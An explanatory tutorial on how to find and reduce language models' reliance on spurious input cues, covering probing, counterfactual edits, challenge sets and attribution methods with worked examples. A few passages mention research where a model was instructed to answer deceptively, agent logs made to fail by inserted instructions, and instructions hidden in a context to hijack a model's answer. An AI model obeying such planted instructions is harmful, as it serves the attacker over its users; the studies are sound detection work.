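# Finding and correcting the input cues a language model relies on

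## What it means for a model to rely on a cue

A language model is a program that uses the text so far to compute how probable each possible next piece of text is. It can give right answers for the wrong reasons. For example, if a phrase, format or writing style appeared alongside the right answer in its training text, the model may respond to that feature instead of the substance of the question. A cue is any property of the input that a model could use to reach its output, from a single word to the overall length or tone. Researchers have built methods to find which cues a model uses and to reduce its reliance on cues that should not determine the answer.

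In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) asked a model "Where is Paris located?" and it answered "France". It also answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but has the same grammatical pattern.

That example is more striking than typical. To measure the effect, Shaib and colleagues further trained three sizes of OLMo-2, a family of open models, on facts in which each kind of relation always had its own grammatical pattern. The models then gave the correct answer only 13 to 24 percent of the time when the prompt was nonsense in the right pattern. When antonyms replaced the key words, in prompts like "Where is Paris undefined?", they gave it 90 to 93 percent of the time, about as often as with the original wording. The models were relying partly on the pattern and not only on memory of which names go together, since accuracy fell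 from 92–94 percent to 40–51 percent when the same names appeared in the pattern for another kind of fact.

### Tokens, hidden states and gradients

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, and looks up a vector of numbers for each one, called the token's embedding. A stack of layers rewrites these vectors. In each layer, an operation called attention lets each position take in information from other positions. The vector at one position in one layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its list, and converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. It writes an answer by picking a token, appending it to the input and repeating the process. Some models also feed hidden states back in as intermediate steps without turning them into text. The same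 process can also classify text. For example, one can ask whether a review is favourable and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token.

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to lower a loss. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller set of texts chosen for some task.

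The direction of each adjustment comes from the gradient, the list of slopes of a function with respect to the numbers it depends on. For a small change $\delta$,

$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta .$$

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters. One can also freeze the parameters and take the gradient of the output with respect to the embeddings or hidden states. This gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if one of those numbers changed slightly. For example, *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) takes the difference between a model's logits for "True" and "False" and averages the size of its gradient over many statements. The approximation holds only for small changes, so it can't be relied on to predict the effect of deleting a word, which is a larger change.

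### A site tag and the word "excellent"

In an invented example, the task is to decide whether a reviewer liked a product. The dataset has 1,000 reviews, half positive and half negative. A tag naming the website of origin appears in 95 percent of the positive reviews and 5 percent of the negative ones. The word "excellent" appears in 80 percent of the positive reviews and 20 percent of the negative ones.

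*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) defines a task's relevant features as the input features that should decide the task as intended. A correlation between the target and any other feature is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. In this case, "excellent" is a relevant feature, the link between tag and label is a spurious correlation, and a model that relies on the tag has taken a shortcut. The correlation would be just as spurious if the tag matched the label in every review.

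Whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues use photographs of land birds and waterbirds in which the background correlates with the kind of bird. The background is spurious if the aim is to classify birds by their own characteristics, but if the aim is to classify them by habitat, the background is relevant and the plumage is not. Likewise, for someone sorting the reviews by website, the tag is the relevant cue and "excellent" is the distraction. No statistic computed from the data alone can determine which cues are spurious, so someone has to specify the task.

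Some spurious correlations exist in the world. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so even a perfect sample would show that correlation. Others come from sampling, as when a dataset's favourable reviews come mostly from one website and its unfavourable ones from another. Sampling-induced correlations can also be deliberate. *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024) describes a method that finds words which occur disproportionately with one label, discounts the frequent ones because their correlations tend to be genuine, and injects the rest into a dataset to promote shortcut learning. Its examples of such words include the names of famous film-makers, which are a close equivalent of the review tag in real text data.

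A confounder is a common cause of a cue and the target, which makes them correlate even though neither causes the other. Suppose one website invites reviews only from customers who came back for a second purchase. The website puts its tag on the page, and its choice of reviewers makes a favourable verdict more likely, but adding the tag to a review would not change the reviewer's opinion. Machine-learning papers often use "confounder" for the misleading cue itself, and Steinmann and colleagues recommend keeping the word for its causal sense. They also warn that dealing with confounders does not remove every shortcut. If the website awarded a "recommended" badge after reading a favourable review, the badge would be an effect of the verdict, and the two would correlate without a common cause. A model that relied on the badge would fail once badges were awarded for other reasons.

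### Reliance as a response to intervention

Measuring accuracy on more reviews from the same source cannot reveal the shortcut. A rule that calls a review positive whenever it carries the tag scores 95 percent on the training set and on any new sample where the tag appears in the same proportions. The rule based on the word "excellent" scores 80 percent, so it looks worse. The order reverses only on reviews where the tag is unrelated to the label. There, the tag rule drops to 50 percent, which is chance, while the word rule stays at 80.

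Reliance is therefore better defined by intervention, as the degree to which the output changes when the cue is changed and everything else is kept the same. If $f(x)$ is the probability of "positive" for review $x$, and $x'$ is the same review with the tag added or removed, then reliance on the tag is the average of $|f(x)-f(x')|$. (Making such edits to real text without disturbing anything else takes some care.)

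Clever Hans was a horse in Germany that tapped out the answers to arithmetic questions with its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that Hans was right 89 percent of the time when it could see the questioner and 6 percent when it could not, because it was responding to cues in the questioner's involuntary changes of posture and face.

It helps to add a third classifier to the two simple rules, namely the best one that anybody could build from the tag and the word on these data. If the tag and the word are independent within each class, its log-odds for "positive" are

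$$\pm\ln 19 \pm \ln 4 \approx \pm 2.94 \pm 1.39,$$

where the first sign is plus if the tag is present and the second is plus if the word is present. The larger term always wins. Even this ideal classifier decides every review by the tag, and the word only makes it more or less confident.

| Classifier | Accuracy in training | Accuracy where the tag is unrelated to the label | Reliance on the tag | Reliance on "excellent" |
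|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag rule | 95% | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Word rule | 80% | 80% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Best combination on the training data | 95% | 50% | 0.81 | 0.16 |

The last row also shows that a gradient can greatly understate the effect of removing a cue. For a review with both the tag and the word, the slope of the probability with respect to the tag (counted as 0 or 1) is only about 0.08, because the classifier is already almost certain. But removing the tag lowers the probability by 0.81.

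*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses a narrower measure. It calculates how much more closely a model's decisions follow the shortcut feature than the relevant one, then subtracts the same quantity for a statistically optimal classifier, since some use of a correlated cue is optimal on the data given. The paper calls the remainder shortcut bias. By that measure, the best combination in the table has no bias, yet it would still be useless on reviews from elsewhere. Better optimisation might fix a model that relies on a cue more than the data justify, but it will not help when the data justify relying on a cue that the task's owner never wanted the model to use.

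### In the data, in the model, in the decision

People often confuse three claims: that a cue is in the data, that the model encodes it, and that the model uses it.

Counting shows whether a cue is in the data, but not whether a model will rely on it. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with deliberately planted cues. In one task, the correct answers to questions about a document contained an irrelevant date; in another, correct solutions to arithmetic problems always contained certain everyday words. The researchers trained Llama 3 models of three sizes with such patterns in either 10 or 90 percent of the examples and compared 162 trained versions. Accuracy often fell at the higher level, but in some arithmetic settings it held steady or rose slightly. These results are evidence about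 harm more than reliance, since a model can rely on a cue without losing accuracy on a particular test. Still, they are a good reason not to call a cue a shortcut merely because it correlates with the correct answer.

To find out whether a model encodes a cue, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the cue from the model's hidden states. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander and colleagues (2020) trained models on tasks that did or did not require a given linguistic property, such as the tense of a sentence, and found that probes could predict the property about equally well in both cases.

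In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested the third claim by removing information from BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, projected the hidden states to remove the information that probe used, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, against 59 percent for guessing the most common answer, yet erasing that information barely changed word prediction accuracy (94.0 percent before, 94.2 after). Erasing information about fine-grained parts of speech reduced word prediction accuracy from 94 percent to 12, while removing random directions reduced it to 56.

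Elazar and colleagues erased the information from the final hidden states, and they suggest that an earlier layer may already have used it. The phrase result therefore shows only that the model does not use the information from that point on.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) found something similar in a much smaller setting, where the right method is known in advance. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, they trained two-layer models to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read the depth of nesting from the hidden states, but deleting the depth direction did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the model's attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection cut it by about one. Further interventions showed that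 the directions that had seemed unused help compute where the attention goes. A null result from one intervention rules out one way a cue could matter, but there may be others.

Tiwari and colleagues used a larger and more recent model, Gemma-2-9B, and instructed it to answer factual statements deceptively. They broke its hidden states into sparse features, which are directions that are each active on few inputs, and ranked them once by their weight in a truth probe and once by the gradient measure described earlier. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were removed, compared with 6 percent for features that ranked high only by probe weight and 1 percent for random ones. The gap was smaller when they repeated the test on five resamplings, at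 10.5 versus 5.9 percent. The shared features were selected partly for gradient sensitivity, so their effect on the output is not very surprising. The 6 percent flip rate is more informative, because it means that most of what the probe read best had little to do with what the model answered.

In the review example, a table of counts shows that the tag correlates with the label, and a probe might show that the model's hidden states distinguish tagged reviews from untagged ones. Neither shows that the model's verdict would change if the tag were removed.

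### Why training picks the tag

In the review example, the model is trained only on texts and their labels, and nothing in them indicates that it shouldn't use the tag. A feature's value in training depends only on how much it lowers the loss. The word "excellent" is the relevant feature, but it is noisier than the tag because many satisfied customers never write it and some angry ones use it sarcastically. A model that assigns each label a probability of one half has an average loss of 0.69 (ln 2) per review. Using the word alone can lower this to 0.50, while using the tag alone can lower it to 0.20.

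Once the model has the tag, adding the word lowers the loss by only 0.04, from 0.20 to 0.16. The word alone would have lowered it by 0.19, so the tag removes most of the pressure to learn anything else. The remaining pressure comes largely from the 50 reviews in which the tag indicates the wrong label. Steinmann and colleagues note that a model with many parameters may memorise such exceptions instead of learning the relevant feature.

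A model's reliance on a cue also depends on how easy the cue is to learn. Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated data with two features, kept the relevant one at 90 percent predictivity, and made the other less predictive but larger in scale. Networks preferred the less predictive feature when its scale was large enough relative to the other's. Linear models showed almost no such bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and more layers made it worse. In the same way, a language model could rely on a fixed string instead of judging tone, even if the string predicted the label less reliably.

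The usual mathematical account uses the neural tangent kernel, a description of very wide networks in which training fits different patterns in the data at different speeds. The error along a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks roughly as $e^{-\lambda t}$. If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, 63 percent of the error on the slow one remains when the error on the fast one has fallen to 1 percent. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) therefore measures a feature's availability by how well it lines up with the patterns that the kernel fits fastest. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of the data, that early in training a network learns a spurious feature faster than the relevant one when the spurious feature is both frequent and stronger.

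These results come from idealised networks, synthetic data and images, and they probably apply only partly to language models. A model pretrained on a large amount of text is likely to represent praise and complaint in some form before it is trained on any labelled reviews, which would make the relevant feature far more available to it than to a randomly initialised network.

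## Testing reliance by changing the input

Someone who already suspects that a model relies on a cue, such as the site tag in the reviews, can test this by changing the input and comparing the outputs, without seeing the model's parameters or hidden states. Some of these tests reveal only what is in the dataset, while others reveal what a particular model does with it.

### Training on part of the input

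One of the older tests removes part of the input that the task requires. In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither, so the hypothesis alone should not be enough. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the hypotheses from SNLI, a large dataset for this task. Using single words and word pairs, it chose the right label 67 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, a dataset with more varied text, the classifier scored 52 to 54 percent, compared with 35 percent for the most common label. Poliak and colleagues reported similar biases in several inference datasets the same year.

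The cues came from the way people wrote the hypotheses. For each premise, crowd workers had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. An easy way to write a false sentence is to add a negation, and words such as "nobody" and "never" became strong signs of contradiction. True sentences tended to be short and to use general words, such as "animal" where the premise had "dog". Hypotheses written by language models contain similar cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers succeed on them too. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences also did better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' sentences share some patterns.

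In a partial-input baseline, the researcher keeps only part of each input in the training and test sets and trains a new model from scratch. If the new model scores well, that part contains a cue that predicts the label. This does not show that the original model uses the cue, because the original was trained on whole inputs and, in a sentence-pair task, may have learned to compare the two sentences.

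The baseline's failure does not show that a dataset is free of simple cues either, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) argued in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They added a code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. Word A in the premise and B in the hypothesis meant that the premise implied the hypothesis, A and F meant contradiction, and A and D meant neither. The pair of code words always gave the label, but neither word did by itself, so only a model that saw both sentences could use them. The real SNLI data contains weaker cues of this kind. When Feng and colleagues also gave a hypothesis-only version of BERT the last noun of the premise, its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1 to 74.6 percent, a gain equal to 15 percent of the examples it had been getting wrong.

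Gururangan and colleagues also used their baseline to sort the test examples. They called an example easy if the hypothesis-only classifier got it right and hard if it did not, then tested three models that read both sentences. The best model scored 93.4 percent on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. They concluded that the models relied heavily on cues in the hypothesis. The gap fits that conclusion, but the hard examples may be harder for other reasons. A model that used exactly the baseline's cues would have scored zero on them, so the 72.7 percent is evidence that the models also used other information.

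### Examples on which the cue fails

A challenge set tests the suspected model directly, on new examples where the cue points to the wrong answer. The best-known one for natural language inference is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that models were using three rules of thumb:

- A premise implies any hypothesis that reuses its words. But "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge".
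- A premise implies any unbroken run of words within it. But "The judge beside the lawyer slept" does not imply "The lawyer slept".
- A premise implies any complete grammatical unit within it. But "If the judge slept, the lawyer left" does not imply "The judge slept".

Models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, did very poorly on HANS, and McCoy and colleagues took this as evidence that the models had adopted such rules. The result is about models of that time, and it is weaker evidence than a direct edit would give, because the new sentences differ from the training sentences in more than the cue. A model might fail on an unfamiliar construction without relying on word overlap. The kind of error helps distinguish these explanations, because a model that relies on overlap should wrongly answer "implies" when overlap is high, not just make more mistakes of every kind.

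### Moving the cue and leaving the rest

A minimal edit avoids much of this problem because it changes only the cue in an input. In the review example, each pair is the same review with and without the tag, and the average difference in output is the reliance defined earlier. According to *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) proposed using such counterfactuals to test whether models that read both the premise and the hypothesis rely on the hypothesis alone. The same design can test whether a hint changes the answer a model reaches after writing out its reasoning.

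*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) gives a thorough example. It studied language models that look for mistakes in the logs of agents, which are systems that carry out a task through a series of actions. When an agent fails, a developer can give the log to a second model, the judge, and ask which step went wrong. The main experiment used 311 benchmark logs from ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game. The benchmark's creators had made the agent fail by inserting an instruction into its prompt at one step. In 310 of the 311 logs, the faulty step was also the last one with any written reasoning, so a rule that always picked the last step with reasoning would score 99.7 percent.

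Three general-purpose models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3) found the faulty step in 56 to 59 percent of the logs. Xu and Gao also fine-tuned two smaller Qwen models on the benchmark's labels, training each twice with different random seeds. The fine-tuned models scored 99.7 to 100 percent on tasks they had not seen in training.

To move the cue, another language model wrote a sentence of plausible reasoning for each empty step after the error. The model was not told which step was faulty, and its sentences did not mention mistakes. This extended the reasoning to step 30, the last step of every log, and left the faulty step unchanged.

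| Judge | Accuracy on original logs | Accuracy with reasoning added after the error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B fine-tuned (two runs) | 99.7%, 99.7% | 64.0%, 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B fine-tuned (two runs) | 100.0%, 99.7% | 2.3%, 0.6% |

One might expect a judge that relies on the cue to follow it to step 30. If $f(X)$ is the judge's answer for log $X$, $c(X)$ is the step the cue points to, and $\tau$ is the edit that moves the cue, then the follow rate is

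$$\Pr\big[f(\tau(X)) = c(\tau(X))\big],$$

calculated over the logs where the judge originally chose the step the cue pointed to and the edit moved the cue. For the fine-tuned judges, this rate was at most 8.4 percent. They mostly moved to other steps after the error, often near the end. A judge can therefore depend on a cue without following it, and a test that reported only the follow rate would have missed the shortcut.

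The added text might have confused the judges for reasons unrelated to the cue. To estimate this effect, Xu and Gao used a classifier that scored each step separately and so could not detect where the reasoning stopped. It lost 9.0 percentage points on the edited logs, far less than the 31 to 99 points that the fine-tuned judges lost. In another control, they added a generic sentence to every step before the error, which left the end of the reasoning in place. They tested two fine-tuned judges this way, and neither lost any points. When they added the same sentence after the error, the four fine-tuned judges lost between 1.3 and 59.2 points. So the evidence that these judges relied on the cue is strong, but the measured amount of reliance depends heavily on the edit and the training run.

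The logs contained a second cue, in the wording of the faulty step. The step-by-step classifier found all 311 errors in the original logs, giving weight to ordinary words such as "already" and "so". Rewording the faulty step changed the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 by less than 1.5 points, which is within the range of chance. But the classifier still found 273 of 285 errors after the rewording, so much of the cue had survived, and the small changes in accuracy do little to rule out that the models relied on it. The faulty steps may also have stated their mistakes plainly enough for a careful reader to spot, in which case some of the wording was relevant to the task.

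Equal scores can also come from different methods. On a second benchmark, AFTraj, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that was given one turn at a time each located 82 of 163 errors, but 36 of these were the same. The classifier located more of the errors that researchers had inserted (65.7 percent against 48.1) and far fewer of the errors that agents had made themselves (20.0 percent against 54.5).

Some labels in this field may be little more than a convention. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that only 11.1 percent of the failures on τ-bench, a benchmark for agents, had a decisive step that replaying the run could verify. Rules based on position alone could exploit the other labels. On the verified failures alone, even the best such rule did little better than chance.

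### Comparing two sets of answers

In ordinary use, a language model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so its answers vary even when the input doesn't. If a model recommends a treatment 70 percent of the time, two runs on the same prompt will disagree 42 percent of the time. A single changed answer after an edit is therefore poor evidence that the edit mattered. If the model's probabilities are available, researchers can compare them directly for the original and edited prompts. Otherwise, they have to sample many answers to each prompt and compare the two distributions.

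Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, do this for each word in a prompt. Their method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis, works as follows:

1. Sample 40 answers to the original prompt.
2. Choose a word, ask a language model for close synonyms, and put one of them in its place. For example, "accused" might replace "defendant".
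3. Sample 40 answers to the changed prompt.
4. Turn each answer into a vector with a separate embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together. Two phrasings of the same advice should then count as nearly the same answer.
5. Calculate the energy distance between the two sets of vectors.
6. Mix the 80 vectors together, split them at random into two groups of 40, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this 500 times. The p-value is the share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the real one.
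7. Repeat for the other synonyms and any other places where the word occurs, and average the results.

If $Y$ is the set of answers to the original prompt, $Y'$ is the set of answers to the changed prompt, and $\bar d$ is the average distance between answers drawn from two sets, the energy distance is

$$E = 2\,\bar d(Y,Y') - \bar d(Y,Y) - \bar d(Y',Y').$$

The measured effect is large when answers to different prompts are further apart than answers to the same prompt. Step 6 then shows how large the effect tends to be when answers differ only by chance. In a medical example, even the five words with the largest measured effects had no statistically significant influence on the answers.

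Like attribution methods that mask words one at a time, this produces a score for every word. But swapping in a synonym tests whether the model relies on the particular word rather than its meaning. If a model relies on praise, replacing "excellent" with "superb" should hardly change its prediction, so the word will get a low score even though its meaning was decisive. Also, if someone tests 60 single swaps at the usual 5 percent threshold, about three will look significant by chance, so a highlighted word is better treated as something to investigate than as a finding.

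Rauba and colleagues ranked the words of a prompt by their effect on each of seven models, and the rankings agreed weakly at best. The rank correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was 0.14, and the highest for any pair was 0.44. The researchers attribute the weak agreement to real differences between models, but noise in the scores could also cause it. Comparing repeated runs on one model would help separate the two explanations.

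### Irrelevant prompts and misleading examples

Researchers can also add text that should have no bearing on the answer. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for irrelevant instructions that changed how well models did on benchmarks. A language model wrote 24 prompts about things like tone, ritual or persona, and a filter rejected any that used words connected with the task, such as "equation" or "calculate" for mathematics. The researchers tried the remaining prompts on training questions, kept the five with the highest accuracy, and had the language model write 24 variations on them. After three rounds, they chose the best prompt on a validation set and tested it on new questions.

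With Qwen3.5-27B, the largest of the four models, the irrelevant prompts averaged 73.2 percent across seven benchmarks. Prompts from an optimiser that knew the task averaged 68.0 percent, and the best general-purpose reasoning prompt averaged 60.1 percent. With the three smaller models, the irrelevant prompts scored 0.2 to 1.1 points below the best alternative.

Similar searches found prompts that pushed models towards particular answers. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, Llama-3.2-1B chose option A 35 percent of the time when told to always pick the first answer, and 82 percent of the time with prompts from the search. However, the researchers had asked for prompts about being first, so these were somewhat relevant to the goal. For other goals, a plain instruction worked far better. Qwen3.5-27B answered 66 percent of arithmetic questions with a prime number when told to, but only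 15 percent when given an irrelevant prompt.

It is less clear what in these prompts produces the effect. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen3.5-27B did as well with gibberish that kept only the instructions about answer format as with readable irrelevant prompts (55.2 percent against 54.4), so some of the improvement may come from those instructions. The prompts also did not always transfer between benchmarks. OLMo-3-7B scored 14 percent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with a prompt found for medical questions, compared with 90 percent with the prompt found on GSM8K itself. When Batorski and colleagues searched on all the benchmarks together, they did find single prompts that worked across them. Their results show that irrelevant text can affect accuracy a great deal, but they do not isolate a cue, since two prompts from such a search may differ in almost every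 respect.

Examples in a prompt can introduce a shortcut that the model did not learn in training. In in-context learning, the model learns a task from a few solved examples placed before the question, without any change to its parameters. If every example review that mentions flowers is positive, the model may label a new review positive because it mentions flowers.

Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, survey many cases of this, all in models from before 2025. The cue can be a word, a category such as city names, the position of the answer in a passage, or a writing style. It can also be the labels. If A is the answer to most of the examples, models become more likely to answer A. Several of the studies found that larger models were more prone to such shortcuts, possibly because they are better at learning new patterns from examples, including patterns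 the user never intended.

Song and colleagues distinguish these acquired shortcuts from preferences that a model already has, such as favouring the first option in a list. To tell them apart, one can keep the final question fixed and compare prompts whose examples pair the cue with one label to prompts whose examples pair it equally often with each label. If the model favours the same answer in both cases, the examples probably did not cause the preference.

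### When the edit changes more than the cue

The main weakness of all these tests is that an edit may change more than the cue. Removing a word can change what a sentence means, or leave text so awkward that the model has seen little like it. The output may then change because of the new meaning or the awkwardness. The problem is worse for properties such as tone, which are hard to change without rewriting most of the text.

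One control is a sham edit, which disturbs the input in a similar way but leaves the cue unchanged. Suppose deleting the site tag from reviews changes the probability of "positive" by 0.30 on average, and deleting an equally long page number from the same line changes it by 0.05. Then the tag plausibly accounts for only about 0.25 of the 0.30 change. The sham edit has to closely match the real one, so deleting a whole sentence would be a poor comparison for deleting a tag.

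*What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (2026) applies this idea to models that answer questions from documents found by a search. The researchers took questions a model had answered wrongly and either added supporting evidence or deleted text that gave no support. Both edits also change the prompt's length, so the researchers compared the results with sham edits matched for length and position. The effect was still 22 percentage points for adding evidence (95 percent confidence interval 18 to 27) and 10 points for deleting text (8 to 13). The content of the edits mattered, although this does not show how the model used it internally.

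Another control is to check the edits. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the editing model must change only the shortcut, leaving even clumsy phrasing as it is. It may also report that a clean edit is impossible. A second model then judges each rewrite. If a rewrite fails, a third model corrects it once, and the researchers discard it if it fails again. They don't need all these steps when the cue is a separate sentence of opinion in a mathematics problem, because they can remove or replace that sentence exactly.

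A judging model may miss the same changes in meaning that the editing model missed, so human checks are still useful. Xu and Gao reviewed 60 of their rewordings by hand and rated 56 as equivalent and 4 as slightly different. Discarding failed edits also limits the test to inputs from which the cue can be removed without changing the meaning. A model may rely on the cue to a different degree in texts where the cue is harder to separate from the meaning.

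## Scoring each part of the input

Most of the tests described so far need someone to name a suspect cue first. Attribution methods instead give each token, word or sentence in the input an attribution score, a number for its contribution to a specified output. Different methods often give different scores, and a very small example shows why.

Suppose a review names its website twice, in a tag at the top and again in the footer. Let $a=1$ if the tag is present and $b=1$ if the footer is present, and let the model's score for "positive" be

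$$f(a,b)=\min(1,\,a+b).$$

Either mention alone brings the score to 1, and adding the other doesn't change it. The model clearly relies on the website's name. The remaining question is how much of the score to attribute to each mention when both are present.

### Gradients and paths

The method that needs the least compute takes the gradient of the output with respect to each token's embedding, which gives a list of slopes for each token. A common way to combine them into a single score, called gradient × input, is to multiply each slope by the matching number in the embedding and add up the results. One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give scores for all the tokens.

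In the example, $f$ is flat around $a=b=1$, so both cues get a score of 0. The same flattening made the site tag's slope misleadingly small in the earlier classifier.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients to get around flat spots. The method starts from a baseline $x'$, an input meant to carry no information, and adds up the gradients along a straight line to the real input $x$:

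$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

With a baseline of $a=b=0$, both cues grow together from 0 to 1. The slope with respect to $a$ is 1 until both cues reach 0.5, where their sum hits the ceiling, and 0 after that. The integral is therefore 0.5, so each cue gets a score of 0.5.

The two scores add up to 1, which is the full difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds in general for functions that are smooth enough:

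$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)=f(x)-f(x').$$

It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up slopes along a path gives the total change. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5 percent of the correct value, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the sum and adding points if it is inaccurate.

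Choosing a baseline for text is awkward. Sundararajan and colleagues use embeddings made entirely of zeros, but neither these nor the points between them and the real prompt correspond to any text. They justify this by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. In a model that classified questions by the type of answer they called for, the method produced sensible scores for phrases like "how many". It also showed that the model treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

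Sundararajan and colleagues also defend the method with axioms. For example, two networks that compute the same function should get the same scores, and an input that the function ignores should get zero. Among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only the one that uses a straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. The proofs narrow the choice of method but don't show that the chosen method suits a particular question.

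### Deletion and surrogate models

Deletion is closest to the definition of reliance by intervention. The score of part $i$ is the drop in the output when that part alone is missing:

$$D_i=f(x)-f(x\text{ without }i).$$

It needs only the probability of the output, not access to the model's weights, but it takes a separate run for each part. In the example, both scores are 0 because removing either mention leaves the other, which keeps the output at 1.

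Surrogate methods delete several parts at a time and then fit a simpler model to the results. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) deletes random groups of features and fits a linear model that predicts the original model's output based on which features remain. The fit gives more weight to versions closer to the original input. Each feature's score is its coefficient in the linear model.

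Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapted this approach to text that a language model generates from a supplied context, such as a news article. Their method works as follows:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Make a shortened context by keeping each sentence with probability one half.
3. Compute the probability $p$ that the model gives to its original response, or to one statement in it, when it reads the shortened context.
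4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 32 times.
5. Fit the linear model

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}\approx w_0+\sum_i w_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ was kept and 0 if not. The fit penalises large coefficients in a way that sets many of them to exactly zero. The coefficients $w_i$ are the scores.

In one example, 32 shortened versions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and the number of runs needed grows mainly with that number, not with the length of the context. The runs take about 32 times as much compute as generating the response, but they can happen in parallel and be reused to score other statements in the response.

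Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini by deleting the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how much less probable the response became. With 32 runs, ContextCite did at least as well as gradients, attention weights and text similarity. Attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. They also hid instructions in the context to hijack the model's response, and ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95 percent of the time.

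A plain linear fit to all four combinations of the two website mentions gives each mention a coefficient of 0.5. The fit is poor because it predicts 0.75 with one mention and 1.25 with both, when the true value is 1 each time. The fit gets worse with more copies. If the website's name appears $k$ times, one copy matters only when the random deletions have removed all the others, so its coefficient is $1/2^{k-1}$. With five copies, each has a coefficient of about 0.06, and the five together account for less than a third of the output.

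Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their method to struggle in this situation. They suggest setting aside a few shortened contexts and checking whether the linear model predicts the results. Deleting text can also change the meaning of what remains, like the edits described earlier. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", removing the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

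### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Applied to a prompt, it adds the parts one at a time in a random order, credits each part with the change in output when it arrives, and averages over all possible orders. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ parts and $f(S)$ is the output when only the parts in $S$ are present, the value of part $i$ is

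$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big].$$

In the example, the mention that is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding the other changes nothing. Each mention comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a score of 0.5.

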